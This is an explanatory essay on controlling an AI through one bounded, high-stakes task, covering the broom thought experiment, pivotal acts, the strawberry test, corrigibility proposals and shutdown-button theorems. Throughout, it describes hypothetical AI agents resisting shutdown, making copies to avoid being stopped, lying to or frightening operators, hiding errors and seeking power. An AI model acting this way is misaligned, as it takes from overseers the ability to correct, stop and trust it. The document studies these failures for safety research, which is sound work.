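# How Much Control Is Needed to Direct an AI Safely Through One Bounded, High-Stakes Task

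## The problem of one bounded, high-stakes task

Much research on AI safety concerns systems that would run for years and look after many human interests at once. A narrower line of work considers an AI that should do one limited, high-stakes job and then stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked out much of the problem in the 2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. They were considering artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across most fields at least as well as people do. They hoped that such a system would not need to share all of its makers' values if it did the job, let its operators stop it and left everything else alone. Its operators are the people entitled to give it the task and to stop it.

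### The broom and the cauldron

MIRI's standard illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, treats the spell as a computer program. The program's utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adding the results. The broom takes the action with the highest expected utility it can find in the time it has.

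With only two outcomes the sum is short:

EU(action) = P(full) × 1 + P(empty) × 0 = P(full)

Suppose that after the last necessary bucket the broom estimates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full. Stopping there has an expected utility of 0.999. Another bucket, in case the cauldron has a leak, would raise the probability to 99.99% and the expected utility to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but the program gives no weight to water, time or Mickey's floor, so the broom fetches the bucket. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, expresses the problem as an inequality: the expected utility of continuing is greater than that of stopping. The inequality still holds at 99.99%, and it will hold for as long as any action can raise the probability.

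A deadline and a lower standard do not help. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives the broom until 1 p.m. and counts the cauldron as full at 90%. The broom can now easily reach the top score, but it never becomes certain that it has, because its camera or its memory of having looked may be faulty. A careful reasoner gives no factual claim a probability of exactly 1 (a principle known as Cromwell's rule), so some more laborious plan always has a slightly higher expected score.

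Mickey could add what the broom's utility function leaves out. Soares sketches a human's version, with −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death "and a whole lot more". With the flood penalty alone, a broom that would gain 0.0009 points from another bucket stops adding water once the chance of a flood passes 0.009%, or about one in 11,000. But this protects only against harms that Mickey thought to list.

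He could also change the rule for choosing plans. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, say 0.95, so a satisficing broom would stop once the cauldron was 99.9% likely to be full. According to Arbital, this rule does make the task limited, as far as anyone knows. It removes the incentive to go to excess but still permits it. A plan that floods the whole workshop also clears 0.95, as does one that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1 p.m.

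In the film, Mickey takes an axe to the broom, and the pieces become more brooms. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a talk that Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, explains the extra brooms without assuming any drive to survive or reproduce. They make a full cauldron more likely. If the broom sees a 5% chance that Mickey will stop it before it has finished, a spare broom that he overlooks is worth up to 0.05 in expected utility, more than fifty times as much as the extra bucket. Yudkowsky concedes that a cartoon is not evidence. The argument depends on the inequality, which applies only to agents that actually maximize expected utility.

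### Limited orders and open-ended aims

A task is bounded if an agent can complete it with limited time, space, knowledge and effort, and if more effort does not keep improving the result. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not bounded. "Fill the cauldron" sounds bounded, but it becomes open-ended when a program turns it into "make a full cauldron as probable as possible". A subprocess can also introduce an open-ended goal, such as saving as much memory as it can, even if the system as a whole was given a modest task. Soares therefore asks that no part of the system have an open-ended goal.

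Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of such limited orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term aims on its own judgment. Yudkowsky's case for the genie is mostly practical. A genie can ask its operators questions before and during the job, and its builders can try to limit its powers to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A genie's job also ends. Telling an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than conveying everything that people value. By Arbital's estimate, building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

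The drawback of a genie is that it tempts its operators to misuse it for as long as they can give it orders. The makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet hold any special power over other people. An AI that does one task and stops would shorten the period of temptation for its operators, though somebody would still have to choose the task.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on that page that the genie adds much safety. He compared it with an AI that predicts what order its operators would give and carries it out. The added danger is a wrong prediction, but Christiano expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to foresee that people will not order their own deaths. He also objected that the genie has to wait for a human at every longer-term decision.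 Yudkowsky answered that an AI could more easily learn to avoid needless effects, and to report the large ones it expects, than learn to predict human judgment in full. He put the probability that a sovereign is much harder to build at more than 50%, but thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies. Waiting for humans is less of a problem when there is only one order to give, unless the task is long and full of decisions that the operators did not foresee.

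### Why the task has to be a large one

A safe AI is easy to make if it doesn't have to be useful. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an AI suitable for a pivotal act, meaning a single AI-assisted action large enough to end a period of acute danger from other AIs. Arbital defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and until about 2021 researchers also used "pivotal" for catastrophes.

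One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on AI safety in each calendar day. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the danger from other AIs unchanged. Even some people who share the worry criticize the idea. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agrees that humanity should make a large change of course but objects to relying on one person, institution or AI system for the whole change. He argues that an institution does harm merely by being willing to act this way, and that this harm might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act from happening.

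Arbital's *Minimality principle* recommends the least dangerous plan that will stop later AGIs from destroying the world. The safest plan, on this view, is the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may differ from the plan with the fewest risky physical actions. Persuading world leaders to sign a treaty, for instance, involves almost no physical action, but it requires an AI that models and steers human minds. Building molecular machines looks far more alarming, but an AI might manage it while knowing very little about people. Arbital's own example of dangerous thinking is a search for strategies across every possible field at once. The AI's designers would prefer one that searches within a single field for most purposes and needs the operators' permission for each wider search.

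### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky's favorite test case keeps the engineering difficulty of a pivotal act but leaves out the politics. He described it to the podcaster Sam Harris in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018): "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." The task raises no deep moral question and breaks no physical law, but an AI would have to invent new biotechnology to do it. The problem from the cauldron example then recurs with a much more powerful AI. To push the probability of two correct strawberries closer to 1, it could build other superintelligences to help, block its own shutdown, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries. Yudkowsky guessed, without deriving the figure, that getting the strawberries without destroying the universe is "90% of the work, if not 99%".

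In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares adds the requirement that makes this a test of control. The AI must place the strawberries on a plate "and then do nothing else". He says that copying at the level of cells tests capability, because a weak system could not do it. Getting strawberries rather than something else tests whether the builders can direct the AI, and the final requirement tests whether it stops. Soares takes stopping as a sign of corrigibility, the wider property of accepting correction, which includes being honest with operators, keeping the off switch working and building only successors that also obey it. But he allows that the AI might instead stop because it has absorbed a delicate human notion of doing nothing. If a system passed, its builders would therefore be unsure which of these they had achieved.

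Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks it silly to look for provable guarantees. This standard tolerates a high risk, but Yudkowsky applies it to an AI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering, so the painted rock does not meet it. The standard limits the chance of mass death from the whole undertaking and leaves open how reliable the off switch must be and how much incidental damage is tolerable.

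### Three properties

The broom goes wrong in three ways that call for different remedies. First, it defeats Mickey's attempts to stop it, so it lacks shutdownability, the property of stopping when an operator asks, without trying to prevent or cause the request. The condition about causing the request matters if, for example, Mickey gives the broom a suspend button and a score of 1 for suspending itself whenever someone presses it. Suspending is easier than making sure the cauldron is full, so the broom has reason to trick Mickey into pressing the button.

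The broom also doesn't stop when it has done enough. Limited optimization, or mild optimization, means seeking an adequate solution instead of the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyday laziness is a poor model for it. A lazy person who could build a hard-working servant might do so and leave everything to it, and an AI that merely avoids effort could do the same. They predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce a superficial fix that fails as the AI grows more capable. They present this as a forecast from informal reasoning.

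The broom also floods the workshop. This is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require, and an AI for one bounded task should cause few of them. Yudkowsky's Stanford talk considers subtracting a measure of the broom's impact from its score, then shows how easily such a measure can go wrong. An AI told to cure cancer with as little effect on the world as possible might make sure the patients die anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

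A system can have one of these properties without the others. The satisficing broom may still flood the room, and a broom that stops on request may do all its damage before anyone asks it to stop.

### Utility, decisions and instrumental convergence

Real machines need not contain anything like the broom's utility function. Yudkowsky uses one anyway, arguing that agents without one waste resources. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will pay to travel in a circle. An agent that avoids this kind of waste behaves as if it had a consistent utility function, whatever its internal workings. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same assumption because it is standard in the field, but he is skeptical of the argument that optimization must turn every capable agent into a maximizer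 of expected utility.

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree, in which each branching is either a choice by the agent or a chance event, and only the final outcomes have utilities. Machine learning researchers more often use a Markov decision process. The world is in one of a set of states, such as "cauldron half full, broom running". The agent picks an action, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. States give rewards, and the agent tries to get the largest total. Since the process may never end, the total discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value.

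In this setting, an agent loses most of its reward if it is shut down early. An agent that receives 1 at every step, starting now, has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If an operator switches it off after the first step and it receives nothing from then on, its total is 1, a loss of 9. The loss is the same whether the agent is rewarded for making paperclips or writing poetry.

The instrumental convergence thesis generalizes the point by holding that many different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers use this name for claims of very different strength and move between them without distinguishing them. He argues that even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that many intelligent agents will pursue it, let alone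 until they have permanently disempowered humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

Nothing restrains the broom in this way, because its utility function covers only the cauldron. Thorstad replies that capable systems need not be given their goals in such a bare form. He told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can recognize the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it were trying to raise a score and had the means to carry out such a plan.

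Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He considers what most utility functions would favor if they were drawn at random. He finds that power is useful, but that without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. In those cases the thesis predicts little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI able to carry out a pivotal act could well be such an agent, even if its orders are limited.

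Which of the three properties does an AI need to carry out one bounded, high-stakes task, and how strongly does it need each? Can a single system have them all and still do the job?

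## Arguments about which properties are needed

Nobody has built an AI that could copy a strawberry cell by cell, so researchers start with arguments about which properties such a system would need. Arguments can help them find an overlooked requirement or an assumption on which a proposal depends, but give little idea of how often a real system would fail. Researchers have defended at least five answers, which differ mainly in whether they rely on a combination of imperfect limits, a single aim, the AI's knowledge of people, its weaknesses, or its scruples.

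### Many separate limits

In 2022 Yudkowsky listed the principles he would build into a machine meant to do one job without destroying the world. The list appears in a serialized novel, in which engineers from a more careful civilization plan how they would build such a machine in a hurry, and hope they never have to. They don't believe their safeguards would make it safe. The list has fourteen working principles, a moral condition (the machine must not be conscious) and a final idea that the engineers decline to use.

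Three of the principles guard against excess. The task must be bounded, and so must every piece of thinking within it. The machine looks for ten examples of something rather than all of them, and thinks for five minutes rather than until it succeeds. It also stops at the first adequate solution, because searching hard for the best one tends to produce extreme solutions that break things nobody was thinking about. Its scores run only from 0 to 1, and it halts with an error if a possibility less likely than one in a million starts to influence its plans. Without such bounds, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion points would weigh as much as a certain loss of 1,000.

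Another five properties limit the AI's effects outside the task. The AI looks for a plan with few effects beyond those of almost any ordinary way of doing the job. It prefers common materials to specially engineered ones. If the job divides into stages, a separate copy handles each stage and considers nothing past the end of it. A checker, which may think somewhat harder than the planner, answers yes or no on whether a one-day plan will have effects over the next year. The planner never gets to optimize against those answers. The AI also has an off switch. Yudkowsky's engineers think the easy part is building an AI that lets people press the switch and doesn't manipulate them into pressing it. They also want a switch on every machine and plan the AI produces.

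To keep people involved, the AI should think in concepts close to those of its operators and leave them any critical step they can do themselves. Having it explain a plan they cannot understand afterwards is a poor substitute, because it would then be choosing words for their effect on the operators' minds.

The other four properties restrict what the AI thinks about. It learns only what the task requires and keeps different fields separate. Its designers specify what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. It doesn't model other minds in detail. It also contains no full description of what its operators value, because a single sign error or successful act of blackmail could cause an AI that maximizes such a description to minimize it instead.

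Yudkowsky illustrates why he wants the limits to overlap with an AI that begins to suspect it is inside a simulation run by hostile aliens, who will inflict an enormous penalty unless it shapes its plan to suit them. A cap on penalties would shrink the threat, a floor under probabilities would flag it as an error, and a ban on modeling other minds would prevent the thought. Any one of these would be enough if it worked. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But independence is a strong assumption. Permitted lists, small side effects and readable thoughts all require the machine's concepts to match its makers', so a single mismatch could make all of them fail.

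Christiano thought such a list was at the wrong level of abstraction. A designer needs to know what about a system's training or workings makes it corrigible, and "shuts down when asked" is only a symptom. His own suggestion starts with a cleaning robot that breaks a valuable vase. The owner is happiest if the robot reports the accident, less happy if it quietly sweeps up, and angry if it clumsily tries to hide the damage. But if it buys an identical vase and lies flawlessly, the owner notices nothing and gives it the best rating of all. Honesty and successful deception therefore both earn high ratings, while the behavior between them is rated badly. Shutdown follows the same pattern. An AI gets a good rating if it turns itself off and a bad one if it resists feebly, but if it overpowers its operators, nobody is left to rate it.

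This explains corrigibility better than the list does, but it offers no method for keeping an AI on the honest side of the gap. When another commenter asked whether the gap would survive among the countless plans available in the real world, Christiano conceded that nobody could yet define a space in which the two kinds of behavior are fully separate. Yudkowsky's limits might help in the meantime. A perfect cover-up usually requires many changes to the world, so it would be harder for an AI that keeps its side effects small. Christiano's objection therefore weakens the list as a theory much more than as a set of precautions.

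### Deference as the only aim

Yudkowsky's engineers decline to use the idea of an AI that understands corrigibility in general and could supply the limits its makers forgot. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished system that may contain errors and that people outside should be able to fix. Uncertainty about its goal would not be enough to make an AI see itself this way. If it believed that the right goal was recorded in its programmers' brains, it might take the programmers apart, read the goal and pursue it. Arbital advises against relying on general deference without particular safeguards such as a suspend button, because nobody could test the deference thoroughly enough to know how a more intelligent version of the AI would behave. General deference might still serve as a backup to those safeguards.

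Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, puts general deference first. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to "guide, correct, and control" it. Harms expects the other properties to follow from this objective. Such an AI obeys an order to draw cats, because orders are one way people correct it. It doesn't build a factory for cat drawings, because its operators could easily ask for a factory later but could not easily undo one.

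In *0. CAST*, the overview of his proposal, Harms argues that it is likely a bad idea to train for corrigibility as one desirable property among many, because an AI with two top-level goals has to trade them off. If it cared as much about acting locally as about being corrigible, it might deceive its operators to keep its effects more local. Harms also doesn't want the AI to value shutdown for its own sake. He imagines a spaceship captain who orders the ship's AI to deactivate while it has the life-support system in pieces. An AI trained only to stop would do so, and the crew might die. A corrigible one would mention the problem and offer to reassemble the system first. The delay is sensible in this case, but it makes shutdown depend on the AI's judgment, and people want an off switch largely for cases where that judgment has gone wrong. Harms would also keep physical switches that cut the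 power.

Harms was optimistic mainly because a mostly corrigible AI lets its operators correct it, including its remaining resistance to correction. He compared this to a marble rolling into a basin. With most other goals, an AI will resist changes to what it wants. An AI that wants 60% paperclips and 40% staples may make only paperclips for now, but it will hold on to its interest in staples in case they become easier to produce. Likewise, if training for human values goes slightly wrong, the AI will defend the error. Repairing a mostly corrigible AI still requires operators to notice the flaw, and he thought the plan's most likely cause of failure was a laboratory seeing good behavior in its tests and releasing the AI too early.

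Yudkowsky expects systems to move away from corrigibility. He argues that a system learns to protect itself and its plans from interference as it becomes competent, and that corrigibility requires an exception for one group of people. He compares this to teaching a system the general rules of arithmetic and then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may not carry over from familiar problems to new ones. Harms called this perhaps the best counterargument he knew, though he had seen no published experiment that demonstrated the effect.

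About a year after publishing the proposal, Harms added serious doubts of his own. He doubted that small adjustments would bring an AI steadily closer to full corrigibility, as the image of the basin suggests. A small change to a neural network can change its behavior greatly, and the next improvement in corrigibility might require a different architecture. Changes that large could move the AI out of the basin. He also came to expect that developers would run out of visible faults long before the AI was reliable. A mechanic who has silenced a noise in an engine can drive the car to check the repair, but testing an AGI that way might itself cause the catastrophe.

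Harms also found an error in the formula he had proposed for an operator's power, which the AI was supposed to maximize. In simplified form it is

power = average of v(f(w, v)) − average of v(f(w, w))

Here v and w are two wishes picked at random, and f(w, v) is what the AI brings about when the operator really wishes for w but acts as if wishing for v. Both terms measure how well the result satisfies v. The first term rewards the AI for doing what the operator's actions call for. Harms subtracted the second term so that a person without power would score zero.

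Suppose the only wishes are tea and coffee, equally likely, and the right drink scores 1, the wrong drink 0 and a ruined universe −100. An AI that always serves the requested drink averages 1 on the first term and 0.5 on the second, so its total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another AI serves the drink if the request is insincere and ruins the universe if it is sincere. It averages −49.5 on the first term and −100 on the second, so its total is −49.5 − (−100) = 50.5. Real operators mostly ask for what they want, so the second AI would usually ruin the universe.

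Harms abandoned the formula except as a cautionary example, and remarked that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the problem. He still thinks corrigibility is the most promising target. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an October 2025 interview with him, essentially no empirical work had tested the idea by then. The case for the proposal therefore still depends on the near-miss argument, which Harms now believes makes the work look easier than it is.

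### Predicting what the operators would approve

Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that a benign AI that acts on its operators' short-term preferences will be corrigible without being designed specifically for it, because people prefer an AI they can correct and switch off. Harms objects that the AI will defer to them only while it understands those preferences correctly. If it gave happiness too much weight, it would have a reason to hide the mistake, because it would judge that correcting it would leave people worse off.

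The low-impact genie that Yudkowsky defended against Christiano on Arbital needs less information about people. It can make a burrito without working out what humanity would think of the long-term effects of AI-made burritos. Christiano replied with a construction that turns any such genie into a predictor. He started with a genie that is safe as long as people supervise it, and described a version that consults them only occasionally, at random. The rest of the time, it predicts what they would say and acts on the prediction. He argued that this version can fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too or if a prediction is wrong. He also made the stronger claim that, as long as the people behave sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe.

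Yudkowsky accepted most of the weaker claim. One reservation was that people who have not seen the previous 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently. He had more doubts about the word "obviously". For example, a person might be able to look into ten barrels that an AI cannot see into. The person reports red balls in the first nine, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, which holds white ones. The error looks absurd to the person, even though the AI's inference was reasonable given its data.

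Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose the operators have a 1% chance of raising some vital objection in each round of questions. An AI that always predicts the most likely answer will never predict an objection, and it will be right in 99% of rounds. But over 100 rounds, real operators would have about a 63% chance of objecting at least once. An AI could avoid this error by predicting each answer as often as operators would give it, but it would need to know those frequencies.

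Yudkowsky also worried that a powerful search for plans people would approve might find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. Christiano agreed that something could go wrong if an AI optimized its plans to get past a predictor. He said his construction did not do this, because it only replaced the supervision in a design that already worked. He also questioned the genie's supposed advantage, arguing that an AI can hardly avoid needless harm unless it can predict what its user would call harm, so the genie needs much the same knowledge of people as the predictor.

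Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement depends on whether designers can specify "few side effects" without first teaching the AI what people care about. If they can, the genie is the better choice for a single task. Christiano warned that the work of consulting people could grow exponentially once their decisions required advice from other AIs that also needed supervision. For a single order, however, predicting their answers instead would save little work and would still add errors. If designers can't specify side effects without teaching the AI what people care about, the genie loses most of its advantage, and its builders also have to break Yudkowsky's own rule against modeling minds.

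### Too weak to need full corrigibility

Mateusz Bagiński of Convergence Analysis, a research group, would rather limit what the AI can do. In 2025 he proposed a "bounded AI" that would be good enough in one field to be worth using but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. He argues that such a system does not need to be fully corrigible. He pictures a space with one dimension for each ability. One boundary marks the combinations of abilities that could deliver a large share of the benefits of superintelligence, and a higher boundary marks those that could produce a disaster nobody could interrupt. Good systems would lie between the two, and he conjectures that there is room for them.

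He keeps the off switch as a backup. The less certain the builders are about an AI's abilities, the surer they must be that they can interrupt it. The off switch works only if the AI's harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable and the AI is too weak to get around the controls.

This approach then depends on separating useful abilities from dangerous ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a successful example. It has helped biologists a great deal and has no means of taking over anything. Bagiński also cites the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, such as a model that answered PhD-level questions but played tic-tac-toe badly. This is weak evidence, because nobody designed those gaps and a later model can close them. He compares them to dyslexia and dyscalculia in humans, which impair one ability and leave general intelligence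 intact. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core. Neither fact shows that engineers can hold a chosen ability down while they raise another.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's list proposed a way to test whether an AI can learn much outside the field its task requires. The builders of a theorem-proving AI, for example, could give it small sets of examples from unrelated fields, such as human behavior or biology, and check that it learns little from them. They would have to test the complete system, since a model may gain abilities when its users connect it to tools and other software.

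Bagiński admits that the two kinds of ability are hard to separate in many valuable fields, including medical research and software for life-critical systems. Separating them may be hardest for a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes with approval Yudkowsky's view that nothing able to stop every rival AGI is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". An AI that can design molecular machines is dangerous because of the same skill that makes it useful. Its builders could still try to leave out other skills. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie" that understands matter very well but human minds hardly at all, which would make it bad at manipulating its operators. The minimality principle favors such an AI for the same reason. Leaving out those skills would prevent some kinds of catastrophe, but the builders would still have to make the AI stop on request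 and limit its side effects within its own field.

### Motives that are good enough for the situation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks what would lead AIs that have some dangerous options to reject them. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shortly before joining Anthropic. He grants that AIs may end up with strange motives, and that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would ruin the future. But he thinks an AI that follows instructions can be safe without perfect goals, provided it rejects the opportunities it actually gets to resist shutdown or seize power. In his view, how it would behave with unlimited power matters only if it will get unlimited power.

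In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI tries to gain power depends on how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means, how much it fears failure and how content it is with the best permitted option. Suppose it values success at 10, a failed attempt at −10 and the permitted option at 0, and its dislike of the means subtracts 3 whether or not it succeeds. If p is its chance of success, the expected value of an attempt is 10p − 10(1 − p) − 3, or 20p − 13, so the AI tries only if p is above 65%. Its makers can therefore improve safety by reducing its chance of success as well as by changing its motives. Many classic arguments for expecting catastrophe depend on the assumption that the AI is almost certain to succeed, in which case even a slight desire for power is enough to make it try.

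Carlsmith wants a scruple to be more than a 3-point penalty. His model is a person who won't lie now, even if refusing will lead to five lies later. An AI of this kind checks whether each action follows its instructions. It doesn't try to maximize how much it follows instructions over time, which would give it a reason to avoid shutdown so that it could keep obeying. Such an agent may not maximize one fixed utility function, which Yudkowsky considers wasteful. Carlsmith answers that its preferences can be consistent at any moment even if they change from one moment to the next. He adds that the waste may matter very little in practice, much as people gain more from energy and charisma than from perfectly consistent preferences.

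Carlsmith gives more weight to the objection that an AI told to reach some distant goal, but forbidden to lie, will look for a harmful route that involves no lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. Each new prohibition closes one route, and an AI with thousands of routes to power will find another. Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest for AIs of middling ability with few such routes. He is mainly interested in those AIs because he hopes they will help with safety research. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the scruples of AIs that are smarter than people and have alien motives.

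An AI capable of a pivotal act is likely to fall into that second group. A bounded task helps somewhat, since the operators choose the workplace, the tools and the time limit and can study in advance what the AI could do with them. But they want the AI because it can think of things they can't, and they can only list the options they think of themselves.

### Does the strawberry test ask too much?

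One critic of Yudkowsky's test argued that even an AI with excellent values would fail it. About 155,000 people die each day. If copying the strawberry took a day, an AI that cared about human life would have to do nothing about those deaths, some of which it could perhaps prevent, while other developers moved closer to a dangerous AI. It might well refuse to "do nothing else". If so, the test may be harder than the problem people actually need to solve.

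The same critic doubted that training could produce a mind that stops after one success. Training strengthens whatever habits of thought led to a reward. The critic's intuition was that an AI that has learned to create one puppy would probably see ways to create another, and would notice that it must keep running to do so.

Others objected that "nothing else" has no clear meaning, because copying anything disturbs some atoms. A defender of the test replied that Yudkowsky means the AI should not deliberately steer the wider world. The operators could put everything the AI needs into a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and let it do as it likes with the contents. The defender also rejected an easier substitute, a robot that makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, because people understand that job well enough to steer the robot by remote control.

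That reply clarifies the test but doesn't remove the conflict between benevolence and obedience. An AI that cares about the people dying outside the stadium still has a reason to leave. Only an AI that defers to its operators, or cares about nothing beyond the strawberry, would stay. The test is therefore a suitable standard for Yudkowsky's genie and Harms's corrigible AI, but not every AI that fails it is dangerous.

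### The case against planning a pivotal act

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that even planning a pivotal act does harm. He considers a company that intends to use the first safe AGI to shut down all its rivals by force, for example by sabotaging their computers. The company has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world, and these people will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and eventually with one another. Rivals who learn of the plan fear for their property and safety, so they hurry and take more risks. If the company gets its AGI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them, which will make it harder for them to judge whether the AI's off switch is good enough.

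Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denies that the first successful company must therefore destroy the others' hardware. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who did not believe in the danger and who can then help with regulation. Critch also thinks humanity should have the means to disable runaway AI, such as non-nuclear devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he wants somebody other than the AGI developers to plan and build them.

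Critics found this too hopeful. One commenter replied that people who favor pivotal acts have considered governments but expect them not to listen, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. When Critch later sketched a worldwide network of pulse devices that several states and companies would build together, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer on Earth and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded gentler than burning the world's AI chips only because Critch had left the details vague. This is a fair criticism of the network, but it does not answer Critch's point that a company does harm by planning to act alone.

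Another commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* saw a trade-off between technical and political ability. Realistic plans fall between two extremes: an all-powerful AI in someone's basement, which would need no political support, and rule over the whole world, which would need no AI. The more political support a plan has, the less its AI must be able to do. The commenter wanted a potentially dangerous AI to be as weak as the job allows, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as possible. If the AI only has to do part of the work, its builders can also give it fewer chances to do harm.

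## Theorems about shutdown

Much of the disagreement so far rests on intuitions about how certain kinds of agents would behave. For shutdown, researchers have replaced some of these intuitions with proofs. A theorem applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents far more capable than any that exist. But it doesn't establish whether a particular machine meets those assumptions, so most of the dispute is about the assumptions.

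Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong began this work in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper that shares its title with Christiano's essay. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent with a shutdown button meet five requirements. Three of them make up shutdownability. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, should not prevent a press, and should not cause one. The other two are that any agents it builds should also obey the button, and that it should pursue its normal goal when the button hasn't been pressed. They found no function that meets all five.

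### Paying an agent to be indifferent

In their model, the agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious utility function scores the agent on its normal goal if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the programmers are 50% likely to press. An agent that doesn't try to influence them expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If lying would reduce the normal goal's value to 9 points but cut the chance of a press to 10%, the agent would expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points from lying, so it lies.

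A higher shutdown score reverses the incentive. If shutting down is worth 30 points, leaving the programmers alone gives the agent 20. Frightening them into pressing the button, again with a 1-point penalty and a 90% chance of success, gives it 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9. An agent that can't reach its own button might therefore do harm to make somebody press it.

Armstrong had already proposed a remedy. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would simply try to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent instead. In the 2015 version, the agent receives compensation whenever someone presses the button:

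compensation = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone does

In the example with a shutdown score of 2, an honest agent's compensation is 10 − 2 = 8, so it ends up with 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button. If the agent lies, its normal score falls to 9 and its compensation to 7, so it ends up with 9 points either way, one fewer than if it had been honest. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer affect the compensation, so shutting down is still its best move. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any of its normal score merely to change the chance of a press.

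Under that result, the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and adding a brake that stops them when someone presses the button would lower its score by 0.01 points. Without the brake, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which lowers the shutdown score from 2 to −1,000. The agent gets 9.99 points with the brake, whether or not the button is pressed. Without it, the compensation grows to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent gets 10 either way and leaves the brake out. The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* notes that the compensation subtracts the shutdown score, and treats such a minus sign as a reason for suspicion in any utility function.

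The compensation can also give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score if nobody presses it becomes 10, and the compensation gives the agent that much even after tails. With higher stakes, such an agent might take very risky gambles and plan to have itself shut down whenever one fails.

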